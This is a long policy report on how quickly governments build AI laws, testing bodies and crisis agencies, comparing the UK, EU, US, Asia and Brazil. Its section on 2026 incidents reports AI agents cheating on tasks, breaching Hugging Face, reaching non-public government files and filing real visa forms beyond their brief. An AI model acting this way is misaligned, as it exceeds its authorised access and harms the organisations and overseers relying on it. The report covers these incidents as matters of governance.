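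On 30 November, Burnham told senior MPs that countries should agree on common principles before Britain passed its own law. He wants a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at the G20 summit in November 2027, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) found no timetable for a domestic bill. His position is reasonable, since the leading developers are foreign and a purely British rule would reach few of them. But the summit falls 40 months after the King's Speech promise, and Burnham acknowledged that governments might need safeguards before then. If ministers had published a bill in December 2026 and it had taken 19 months, as the online safety bill did, it would have become law in July 2028, four years after the promise.

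### South Korea

South Korean legislators began proposing AI laws in 2020. In February 2023 a parliamentary subcommittee merged seven bills into one, which would have let companies launch AI products first and delayed regulation until problems appeared. Campaign groups and the national human rights commission objected that this gave people too little protection. The merged bill lapsed in May 2024, when the parliament's four-year term ended.

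South Korea's new parliament tried again, merging 19 bills into the AI Basic Act and passing it on 26 December 2024, about seven months into its term. The vote came 23 days after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and 12 days after parliament impeached him, but the parties had already settled the text in committee that November. An AI law can therefore still pass during a political crisis if legislators have agreed on it beforehand.

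South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with generative AI, and providers of "high-impact" systems must manage those systems' risks. The largest fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least a year.

South Korea's AI law took seven months counted from the start of the new parliament, or more than four years counted from the first bills. A government without any earlier bills should plan on the longer figure, because South Korea's new parliament inherited drafts, objections and officials who knew the subject. South Korea also shows that merging bills isn't always harmful. Its legislators combined competing proposals on one subject, which forced them to settle their differences, whereas Canada's government attached AI to a separate dispute about privacy.

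### Japan

Japan's cabinet approved its AI promotion bill on 28 February 2025. Parliament passed it on 28 May, and it was fully in force by 1 September. The law sets up a strategy headquarters led by the prime minister, requires a national AI plan and asks companies to cooperate with the government. Officials can look into cases where AI has harmed people's rights and give advice, but the law has no fines. Japan relies on existing laws to deal with the use of AI for fraud or copyright infringement.

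A government study group had been working on the subject since August 2024, so the total is about nine months, which is still quick. But this law can never lead to a "first binding result", because nothing in it lets officials compel a company.

### Whether lighter laws moved faster

Across the five cases, proposals that placed lighter burdens on companies generally moved faster. Japan's law had no penalties and passed in three months. South Korea's had small penalties and passed after several years. Canada's and Brazil's bills included fines for large companies of 5 per cent and 2 per cent of their revenue, respectively, and neither has become law. Britain promised rules aimed at the most powerful developers, but ministers never published them.

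Japan's AI law probably passed quickly because it asks little of anyone, so nobody had a strong reason to delay it. A government that needs a quick success may also choose to ask for little. Either way, a country that copies Japan's timetable will probably get a law that asks equally little.

But five countries are too few to establish this, and some light proposals also failed. South Korea's merged bill of 2023 ran into trouble because critics thought it demanded too little. Brazil's Chamber easily passed a short statement of principles in 2021, but it stalled in the Senate, where senators wanted something stronger. It was one of the seven bills the Senate discarded.

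The EU's AI Act is a demanding law that also moved fairly quickly. Its fines, at up to 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, are larger than those in any of the five. It entered into force 39 months after the Commission proposed it, less time than South Korea's first bills took to become law. EU institutions can also carry proposals over between parliamentary terms, whereas prorogation in Canada and the end of a term in South Korea killed unfinished bills.

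Brazil is a better test because the same Chamber handled two technology bills at once. On 3 December 2026 it voted 311 to 160 to pass a competition bill that the platforms' allies had delayed (*Câmara aprova projeto para regular concorrência em mercados digitais* (2026)). The bill would let Cade, the competition authority, impose special obligations on the largest digital platforms. President Lula's government sent the bill to Congress in September 2025, and deputies gave it urgent status in March 2026 (Diario de Pernambuco, *Votação do PL das big techs deverá ficar para a próxima semana* (2026)). The competition bill cleared the Chamber in 15 months, while the AI bill still had no committee opinion after 21 months.

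The competition bill had advantages that the AI bill lacked. The government wrote and pushed for it. Cade already existed, and the bill amended a competition law that companies already knew. National associations of manufacturers, banks and payment companies supported it because their members pay the platforms. The finance ministry estimated that the bill could save Brazilian companies up to 50.6 billion reais. The AI bill would impose duties on a much wider range of businesses, so fewer industry groups have a reason to support it.

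Deputies also weakened the competition bill to pass it. In mid-November the bill could cover platforms that met four of six criteria, such as controlling large amounts of data. By the vote, a platform had to meet all six. The bill now needs the Senate's approval, so it may yet stall as the AI bill did. Its passage is good evidence that a demanding bill can get through a hostile chamber, but weaker evidence that such a bill can become law.

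Britain has a possible counterexample too. On 19 October 2026 the government tabled an AI clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates security rules for services such as energy and water, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. This was three months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their products and punish those that refuse. If she is right, Britain drafted a strong power over AI developers in a few months, after failing for more than two years to publish an AI bill.

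Miller, who runs a company that monitors AI agents, reads the clause more narrowly in *Cyber security*. He says it lets the government gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. When an MP asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. The narrower reading fits the government's stated aim of learning how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats. Burnham has also conceded that the bill does not fully deal with AI.

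Smith objects that the government added the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving Parliament little time to examine it. She also warns that regulation could delay British access to American models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the United States. The British delays happened without any AI law, so much of the delay must have other causes. The four-point gap between Britain and the EU is a better guide to how many more releases heavier regulation might delay or prevent, though it also includes the effect of the EU's privacy and platform laws.

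The clause does not yet place any duty on an AI developer. Ministers still have to consult the industry and write the detailed rules in secondary legislation, and the bill had not finished its passage by 30 November, according to 10 Downing Street. Taking the power to make rules was quick, but the slower work of deciding what developers must do, which held up AIDA, is still to come.

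## Hiring technical experts into government

Governments with the power to inspect AI companies still need staff who can inspect an AI model. Few people have those skills, and AI companies pay them very well. Britain's taskforce assembled a small research team in 11 weeks, while the EU's AI Office took 18 months to appoint the head of its AI safety unit.

### The stages of a hire

Before hiring, a government department needs an approved and funded post. It then advertises the job, assesses applicants, checks the chosen candidate's background and waits for them to leave their current employer. The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring policy for federal agencies, has a model that assigns a number of days to each step.

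| Stage | Days in OPM's model | What can make it longer |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the post and plan the assessment | 8 | Getting money for a new post, which happens before the count begins |
| Advertise and collect applications | 12 | Too few suitable applicants |
| Assess the applicants and choose one | 31 | Written tests, several interviews |
| Make the offer and begin security checks | 15 | A top-secret clearance, which took about eight months on average in 2024 |
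| Wait for the person to start | 14 | Notice periods, which can be three months in Europe |
| Total | 80 | |

The average federal hire took about 101 days in the 2023 financial year, according to OPM, three weeks longer than in the model. That average covers every kind of job and excludes searches that end without a hire, such as when nobody suitable applies or the best candidate gives up after two months and joins a company. Agencies probably fail more often when they look for scarce specialists, so 101 days likely understates how long it takes to fill an AI post.

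The count also excludes any time before a manager confirms that the post needs filling. A new testing unit has no posts to fill until they are in a budget, and most governments set budgets once a year.

### Two empty posts in Brussels

In May 2024 the Commission announced that the AI Office would employ more than 140 people when it began work on 16 June, according to the Law Society Gazette's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). The Commission filled most of the senior posts at once because it already had officials working on AI. Lucilla Sioli, its director for AI and digital industry, became head of the Office, and Kilian Gross, who had coordinated AI policy, took charge of regulation. A day after the Office opened, Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024) reported that only the chief scientific adviser and the head of the AI safety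 unit had not yet been appointed.

The safety unit evaluates the most advanced models. Table.Media's *Executive Moves* (2024) relayed a report that Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two MEPs who had led Parliament's work on the AI Act, would run it. He never took the job, and Sioli filled in until a head was appointed. Bertuzzi's *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (2025) reported the appointment on 19 December 2025.

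Delescluse was already a Commission official, so notice periods and background checks cannot explain much of the 18 months. He has a doctorate in neuroscience and had worked on telecoms policy, mobile roaming charges and technology funding, but he had no specific experience in AI safety, according to a Politico report relayed by the Greek news site ot.gr. The Commission could have made an appointment like this in the summer of 2024. It may have spent the time looking for a specialist and failed to find one it could hire, or it may have been slow to decide.

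The search for the scientific adviser took even longer. MLex reported in *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser* that the Commission first looked among its own staff. More than 100 days after the Office was set up, Petropoulos and Reddel objected in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that the Commission was very unlikely to already employ a suitable scientist. They argued that the adviser would influence who else joined, so a weak appointment would make later hiring harder.

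The Commission advertised the post of lead scientific advisor at the AI Office in November or December 2024. By May 2025 it had received dozens of applications but chosen nobody, according to Kroet's *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*. It was still looking that December. By 1 August 2026, the day before enforcement began, it had appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* describes his field as the verification and control of stochastic systems, which broadly means checking that systems with some randomness behave as they should. The post had been empty for 25 months, about 20 of them after the Commission advertised it.

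These vacancies did less damage than Petropoulos and Reddel feared. The safety unit recruited Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and RAND, Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the British institute, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The Office as a whole hired 27 technology specialists in two recruitment rounds in 2024. It also oversaw the Code of Practice and spent a year talking to developers before its powers began. But the adviser's main task was to guide how the Office tests models, and he arrived only after the Office had settled much of its approach. It is hard to know how much better the work would have been if he had been there from the start.

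### How many people enforce the rules

News reports in 2026 gave several different sizes for the AI Office, mostly because they were counting different groups.

| When | Who is counted | People |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | The whole Office | 100 |
| September 2025 | The whole Office | More than 125 |
| Late July 2026 | The whole Office | 145 |
| Late July 2026 | The AI safety unit | 36, 37 or 38 |
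| Late July 2026 | The regulation and compliance unit | 34 |
| During 2027, if the budget allows | New posts in those two units | 38 to 40 |

The most detailed count of AI Office staff comes from a Commission official quoted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), who gave 145 staff in six teams, with 38 in AI safety. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the safety unit at 36, and Politico put it at 37, differences that could come from one or two people arriving or leaving. Earlier in the year, Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told a member of the European Parliament that the unit had over 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). Either the unit shrank slightly before its powers began or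 she counted people whom the later figures leave out.

The Commission has proposed 38 extra enforcement staff for the AI Office, which is coincidentally also the size of the safety unit. The posts were still only a proposal, dependent on the EU's 2027 budget, when AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the EU was expanding the Office with 38 more people. The European Commission's recruitment notice, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), estimates about 40 jobs over the course of 2027, and the Commission reserves the right to postpone or cancel them.

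If the Commission fills all 38 posts and nobody leaves, the two enforcement units will grow from 72 people to about 110. That could take until the end of 2027. The AI Office grew by 45 people in the 14 months to July 2026, about three a month, and at that pace hiring 38 more would take a year. The Office also reached its promised 140 staff about two years after it opened. The Commission appeared to promise that number for opening day, but may have meant it as an eventual size.

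Critics want many more staff. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, called in December 2024 for at least 200 people in the two units. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Both numbers are hard to check because nobody has supervised these companies long enough to know how much work it takes. The Commission will also struggle to find that many posts. It has about 32,000 employees, the same as in 2016, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The European Commission needs a chief operating officer*, even though the EU has since passed major laws on privacy, online platforms and AI.

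### Pay, nationality and procedure

Recent AI Office job advertisements offered salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, according to Transformer, and EU staff pay little tax on their salaries. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, said these would be good salaries in almost any other sector. But technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year, and the Commission's rigid pay scales leave it little room to raise its offers. The British institute can pay above normal civil service rates, but many of its technical staff still took a pay cut, so governments also need to offer other benefits, such as job security.

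The Commission's new posts offer little job security, with one-year contracts that it can extend to six years in total. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain has asked for both secure contracts and competitive pay. The secure contracts would cost less.

The nationality rules reduce the number of people who can apply. Candidates for the 2027 posts must be EU citizens and know two EU languages. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the European think tank Interface, told Transformer that the pool of AI experts with European nationality is very small, and that the most sought-after often move to the United States or cities such as London and Paris. The British institute says it can hire people of almost any nationality for many technical jobs.

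The EU rules do allow exceptions. In 2023 the Commission chose an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as its chief competition economist and said its rules permitted this under certain conditions. She withdrew after a political backlash, including criticism from the French president, Emmanuel Macron. When the Commission later looked for a scientific adviser on AI, it said it would prefer a European. The law would probably have let it consider a Canadian or an Indian, but the 2023 backlash gave officials good reason not to.

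The Commission also wants a balance among the 27 nationalities. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, doubts that any hard rule requires this and thinks it is an unspoken political wish. However, the European Commission's *Team Leader Technical Requirements, Conformity Assessment and Regulated Products* (2025), a vacancy notice for the AI Office, refers openly to a list of underrepresented member states. Outsiders can't easily see how this affects an individual appointment, but a preference for particular countries must shrink an already small pool of candidates.

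Then there is the procedure. For the 2027 posts it works like this:

1. The candidate registers in a database run by the EU's recruitment office and separately fills in a form for the AI Office, by 8 September 2026.
2. The AI Office stores the forms and searches them whenever a post becomes available.
3. The best matches may have to take a multiple-choice test, and the Office may interview them.
4. The Office can then make an offer, but passing the test does not oblige it to.

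Someone who applied on the last day could wait between four and sixteen months to start, without knowing whether a job would come up. A person with an offer from an AI company is unlikely to wait that long. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, told Transformer that the Office had already lost candidates to other jobs while it processed their applications.

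The Commission opened this call days before its enforcement powers began. It had known the date for two years, so it could have asked for the posts in an earlier budget. The delay was at the first stage, getting the posts approved, so faster interviews would not have helped.

### Buying expertise instead

A government that cannot hire enough experts can pay outsiders for part of the work. In July 2025 the AI Office invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety over three years. Five of the six lots dealt with risks such as chemical and biological weapons, loss of control, cyber-attacks and manipulation, and the sixth was for software to test AI agents.

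Contracting out avoids some of the obstacles to hiring, because a contractor can set its own pay and recruit without the Commission's tests, but it doesn't create more experts. Lawfare describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess the most advanced models as even thinner than the AI Office's own staff. The Office's bidders would have to recruit from the same pool as the British institute and the AI companies. The funding is also modest, at about €3 million a year for three years, compared with about £66 million a year for the British institute.

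The Office can also consult the 60 members of its Scientific Panel, whom the Commission appointed for two-year terms. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) describes them as having experience in frontier AI, engineering and technical auditing, among other fields. The panel has more members than the safety unit has staff, but they only advise, and contractors run only the tests they have agreed to run. The Office therefore still needs employees who can choose the right tests and notice when a result looks wrong.

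### The American talent surge

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI began a recruitment drive across the US government known as the AI talent surge. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) let agencies hire directly for certain AI jobs, skipping much of the usual rating and ranking of applicants, which takes up a large part of OPM's 80-day hiring model. The White House counted more than 150 hires by late April 2024 and more than 200 by late July, nine months after the order.

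That is faster than the AI Office's growth, but the numbers are not directly comparable. The American total covered "AI and AI-enabling" jobs in many agencies. Most wanted to use AI in their own work, so probably only a small share of the recruits could have tested an advanced model for dangerous capabilities. The surge is good evidence that a government can hire technical people quickly when it waives its own rules, but weaker evidence that it can find AI safety specialists.

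Many of these gains did not last. On 20 January 2025 President Trump froze most civilian hiring, and in February agencies began dismissing thousands of probationary employees. Probation normally covers the first year or two in a job, when the government can dismiss someone more easily, so people hired in 2024 were among the easiest to remove. In March the administration also closed 18F, a team of technologists who built software for other agencies. There seems to be no official count of how many of the 200 recruits left.

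In December 2025, ten months after the dismissals began, the same administration announced a US Tech Force, which would recruit about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms.

### When experts leave

When an expert resigns, hiring for the post starts again with a new advertisement. One AI Office specialist, who had evaluated models as a consultant to OpenAI in 2023, joined the Commission in early 2025 and had left by the summer of 2026, according to Politico. Transformer found from LinkedIn profiles that at least two other employees moved to the British institute in 2025. Grosse-Holz had moved in the opposite direction. Moves between public bodies matter less for AI safety as a whole because the experts keep doing similar work, but the AI Office still had to replace the people who left.

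Suppose that experts stay for 18 months on average and the Office needs six months to replace each one. Every post would be empty for a quarter of the time, and a unit with 38 posts would usually have about 28 people. Doubling the average stay to three years would raise that to about 33. Halving the replacement time to three months would have the same effect, but longer stays would probably help more in practice, because a new arrival needs time to learn the tests and the companies.

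The contracts for the new posts may make this harder. A specialist who starts in January 2027 will finish the first one-year contract in January 2028, about a month after most of the AI Act's high-risk duties begin to apply.

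## New agencies built in a crisis

Normally, a department hiring AI specialists has to wait for a budget, a vacancy notice and a security check. After a disaster, governments can hire much faster. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which Congress created after the attacks of 11 September 2001, recruited about 55,000 airport screeners in under a year. If a crisis sped up every part of building an institution this much, governments would have much less reason to build AI institutions early.

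| Agency | Clock starts | Calendar months to the law | Calendar months to taking over the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSA | Attacks of September 2001 | 2 | 14 |
| US Department of Homeland Security | Attacks of September 2001 | 14 | 18 |
| Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority | Fukushima accident, March 2011 | 15 | 18 |
| The EU's single bank supervisor | Leaders' decision, June 2012 | 16 | 29 |

### Laws, money and staff

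Before the September 11 attacks, airlines paid private companies to screen passengers. In 1996 Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration to start certifying those companies, but five years later the agency had still not issued the final rule. On 19 November 2001, 69 days after the attacks, President George W. Bush signed a law replacing nearly all of the companies with federal employees. The law gave the new Transportation Security Administration (TSA) one year to put federal screeners in airports, and the TSA met the deadline at more than 400 of them.

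This speed was expensive. The TSA's contract with NCS Pearson, which recruited the screeners, grew from $104 million to about $742 million, partly because of a decision to assess applicants at temporary sites, including hotels. Government auditors later questioned about $300 million of the spending.

The Department of Homeland Security took longer, because Bush at first opposed a new department. He proposed one in June 2002 and signed the law that November. Most of its 22 component agencies, with about 170,000 staff, joined on 1 March 2003. A national commission had recommended a similar agency in early 2001, so part of the design already existed when the attacks created enough support in Congress to pass the law.

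In Japan, the nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and the Fukushima accident discredited it. The government planned to open a replacement in April 2012, but opposition parties insisted on a more independent body, and parliament agreed on a law only in June. The Nuclear Regulation Authority opened on 19 September 2012, and most of its first staff came from the bodies it replaced. The delay probably produced a better regulator, because the opposition's version gave ministers less control over it.

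Japan could also take more time because its reactors were mostly shut down while it rebuilt its regulator. All of them had stopped running by May 2012, and only two restarted that summer. The TSA, by contrast, took over airport checkpoints that stayed open throughout.

The EU's bank supervisor took 29 months to set up, counting from the decision to create it, but this makes the EU look faster than it was. In June 2012, during a banking crisis in Spain, euro-area leaders agreed that one authority should supervise their banks, and the European Central Bank took over the job in November 2014. The global financial crisis had already exposed weak supervision in 2008, but governments responded with a smaller reform that kept supervision national and added a coordinating body with fewer powers. Measured from the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008, the single supervisor took 74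 months.

### Skill, merged systems and trust

The TSA hired staff much faster than it improved screening. In 2004 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, Clark Kent Ervin, compared federal screeners with private ones the government had kept at five airports as a trial. He told Congress that the two groups performed about the same, "which is to say, equally poorly". In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers had got mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Two years later the failure rate was reportedly still around 80 per cent.

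These tests are harsh, because the testers know the procedures and look for their weak points. The old system was also bad, with annual staff turnover at the private screening companies averaging more than 100 per cent at large airports. The TSA gave the country a stable workforce under one set of rules, which was an improvement. But 14 years after it was set up to find weapons, it was still missing most of them in tests.

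The TSA could hire that fast partly because the law required only 40 hours of classroom training and 60 hours on the job. Learning to evaluate an advanced AI model takes longer than that. Nuclear inspection is a closer comparison, and Japan's improved slowly. In January 2016 a review team from the International Atomic Energy Agency praised the Japanese regulator's independence but recommended stronger inspections and more competent staff. Japan changed the law in 2017, and the new inspection system began in April 2020, more than seven years after the regulator opened.

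Merging existing organisations took even longer. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, put the creation of the Department of Homeland Security on its list of high-risk programmes in January 2003, before the department opened. The auditors warned that even a successful merger of this kind can take five to seven years. The 2013 financial statements were the department's first to all receive a clean audit opinion. Its IT and financial management were still on the high-risk list in 2025.

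The bank supervisor was the best prepared of the four. The law left a year between its legal creation and its first day of work, which the European Central Bank used to recruit about 1,000 people and examine the books of 130 banks. It found that 25 of them were short of capital by a total of €25 billion. But the European Court of Auditors concluded in 2016 that the supervisor had too few staff and relied too heavily on national authorities for inspections. The supervisor imposed its first fine, €2.5 million on an Irish bank, in 2017.

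Japan's new nuclear regulator adopted strict standards within ten months of opening, but gaining the trust of judges and the public took longer. In March 2016 a district court barred two reactors at Takahama from operating, although the regulator had approved them, and the operator had to shut down the one that was running. A higher court overturned the order a year later.

All four agencies took over people or tasks from other organisations. An AI testing body has much less to take over, and it mostly needs the kind of skill that these crises did not help agencies acquire faster. The European Central Bank did recruit specialists quickly, which could be used to argue against building early, but Europe already had thousands of experienced bank supervisors.

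### The AI incidents of 2026

AI had its own shocks in 2026, though none killed anyone. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, cheated on their tasks and breached Hugging Face's systems, according to Khaleej Times' *As AI agent use grows in the UAE* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* (2026).

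In June an OpenAI agent also got into an Australian government portal holding health statistics and reached files that were not public, although investigators found no exposure of patients' confidential data. OpenAI did not notify the authorities until September, according to UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026). A government that plans to act after a shock can't start until it learns of the incident, so a delay like this adds to its lead time.

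In October, Anthropic reported that one of its models had submitted a real US visa form when it was supposed to fill in a practice copy. The copy had failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The department processed none of them.

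Governments responded with a mixture of working bodies, budget lines and promises:

| Response | What exists in early December 2026 | What is only announced |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord, 29 September | A signed text and six companies committed to it | Auditors, internal teams, minimum standards and board committees |
| Super Intelligence Force, October | Four leaders, a charter and a first meeting | A system for reporting incidents, and a report on AI risks |
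| US Justice Department task force | A founding memorandum and two co-chairs | Guidance on prosecutions |
| UK National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million in the Budget | The unit itself |
| UK AI Cabinet Committee | A chair, the prime minister | Any decisions |
| Australian duty to report incidents | 18 recommendations, some wider than reporting | The law |
| Manchester Compact | Four principles and a summit date | A text and signatories |

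### The American response

The White House accord came about 11 weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, roughly the time Congress took to create the TSA after the September 11 attacks. The law creating the TSA gave it money, staff and a deadline. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's digest *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and that Trump, who rejected new federal rules, called it "morally binding".

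This is weak evidence of what the United States would do after an AI disaster. The 2001 attacks killed almost 3,000 people, whereas the 2026 incidents mostly embarrassed companies. Trump had also repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, and a president who doesn't believe in the danger will not treat a near miss as a shock.

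The companies promised to monitor what their models can do, set up teams for this, work with outside auditors and have an independent committee oversee the teams (iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026)). The promises had no published dates until 3 December, when officials met the signatories. The companies then agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim" for the board committees to meet by the end of January.

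If the companies keep to these dates, they will have outside auditors three months after signing, while compulsory audits in Illinois don't start until 2028. But each company hires its own auditor, and the accord sets no legal penalty for ignoring the auditor's findings. Rushed audits of a new kind of system could easily have the same problem as the TSA's checkpoints, which were fully staffed but not very good at finding prohibited items.

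Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other three leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the defence department. The Force began as a committee of officials who already had demanding jobs, which is one reason it could start so fast.

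Within days, the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies that they must disclose incidents immediately. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the Force adopted a charter on 15 October. This began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. The Force also agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cyber-security, biological risks and the control of models. According to a White House account, the Force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

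The demand for disclosure came before anyone had built a place to send the reports. Michael received the job of designing one at the October meeting, and it had apparently not opened by early December. The next day NIST and two security agencies published advice on preparing for incidents during model training. According to Hoefer, the advice is voluntary. The visa applications became the Force's first case only because Anthropic had reported its own model, and a company with something worse to hide might not report it.

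Some of the people involved do have legal powers, and Ferguson's commission is using its existing consumer protection powers to investigate OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over safety risks. The Justice Department created its own task force in a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. The task force will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and absorb the older team that challenges state AI laws. *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (National Law Review, 2026) notes that prosecutors may have to notify it before they open an investigation or bring charges, which could slow them down. A coordinating body is the easiest kind to create in a crisis, but it does not necessarily make the organisations beneath it faster.

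### Britain and Australia

Britain's Budget set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security (2026). It also funded a £165 million programme on AI and biological threats and £70 million for a centre to help the government find weaknesses in its cyber-security, on top of new money for the AI Security Institute. The unit has no published opening date yet. It will probably compete with the institute for many of the same staff, and the institute has a head start in recruiting them.

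The agentic unit's legal position is also unsettled. Byrne asked ministers which reporting duties covered incidents like the one at Hugging Face and whether they were adequate. The AI clause that the government later added to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill may clarify this, but it is not yet law. Until then, the unit's investigators would depend on whatever a foreign developer chose to tell them, or on older hacking laws.

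In late November a cyber-attack forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that AI tools had enabled it, though nobody has established who was responsible. He ordered an urgent investigation and a review of every department's defences. According to 10 Downing Street, the bill would make operators of essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours, but the government has promised only to review whether its own services should come under the rules. Ministers are presenting the bill as part of their response to the attack, but as things stand it might not cover attacks on the department.

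Burnham announced the AI Cabinet Committee on 30 November and will chair it himself. Ministers can form such a committee almost immediately because it needs no legislation, budget or new staff. The committee could still matter a great deal. The taskforce that became the AI Security Institute moved quickly in 2023 largely because the then prime minister took a personal interest in it.

Australia chose the most demanding response of the three countries. Its government wants to legally require AI companies to report rogue-agent incidents to the affected organisation and to the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber-intelligence agency. It hoped to introduce the legislation before the end of 2026. The 18 recommendations that followed the portal breach appeared on 10 November, 47 days after Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed it. They include compulsory reporting of dangerous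 AI behaviour and a review of criminal law. A reporting duty suits a hurried legislature fairly well, because the Directorate already exists and companies do most of the work.

### The institute's letter and the G20 plan

On 29 November 2026 the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, and the institute published the letter the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The directors warned that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". They also wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control,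 calls for global action*.

The directors called themselves "highly uncertain" about whether AI would outpace human control. Their warning is a judgement by people who have tested many models, and readers can't check it as they could a test result. But Burnham, in office only since July, could get advice from a team that the government had begun recruiting three years earlier. A government that started hiring testers after the Hugging Face attack would have had much less information to work with.

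Burnham told MPs about the letter on 30 November, at the hearing where he called for the Manchester Compact on AI safety. Diena.lt's *Andy Burnhamas* reported that he had already promised in September to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency and seek a single set of global principles and standards, so the letter did not produce this plan.

The compact would rest on four principles. Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, the G20 summit will take place on 27 and 28 November 2027, which is 16 months after the attack on Hugging Face.

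Getting the United States to agree will be hard. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (Associated Press, 2026). But his accord with the companies includes outside auditors and controls on what models do, which overlap with two of Burnham's principles. The United States might sign a compact that required little more than the accord, though such a compact would add little to what the companies have already promised.

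A summit agreement would also only begin the work. Euro-area leaders decided to create a bank supervisor in June 2012, and it started work 29 months later. They had a central bank to run it and EU institutions to pass the law, while the G20 has neither. Even if G20 governments matched that pace after Manchester, an international AI supervisor would not start work until April 2030.

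## The durations compared

Britain had a body testing AI models eight months after announcing it, while the EU had still not issued a fine under the AI Act 67 months after proposing it. The table gives the months from proposal to each milestone for each case. For the crisis agencies, the count starts with the disaster or decision that prompted them.

A blank means the milestone had no known date by early December 2026, usually because it had not been reached yet. "None" marks a milestone that a body or text cannot reach because it has no power to compel anyone. Some figures are full months and others calendar months, so a one-month difference means little.

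| Kind | Case and start of the clock | Created | Empowered | First act | First binding result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing body | UK AI Security Institute, March 2023 | 8 | None | 8 | None |
| Testing body | US testing centre, October 2023 | 0 | None | 12 at the latest | None |
| Existing powers | US reporting duty, October 2023 | 0 | 3 (lost at 14) | | |
| Existing powers | China's generative AI rules, April 2023 | 3 | 4 | Probably 5 | 26 at the latest |
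| New statute | EU AI Act, general-purpose models, April 2021 | 39 | 51 (duties), 63 (enforcement) | 64 | |
| New statute | GDPR, January 2012 | 51 | 76 | | 83 at the latest |
| New statute | Digital Services Act, December 2020 | 23 | 32 | 33 | 43 |
| New statute | California, from SB 1047, February 2024 | 19 | 23 | 33 | |
| New statute | New York's RAISE Act, March 2025 | 9 | | | |
| New statute | South Korea, 2020 | At least 48 | At least 61 | | |
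| New statute | Japan, February 2025 | 3 | None | | None |
| New statute | Canada, June 2022 | Bill died at 31 | | | |
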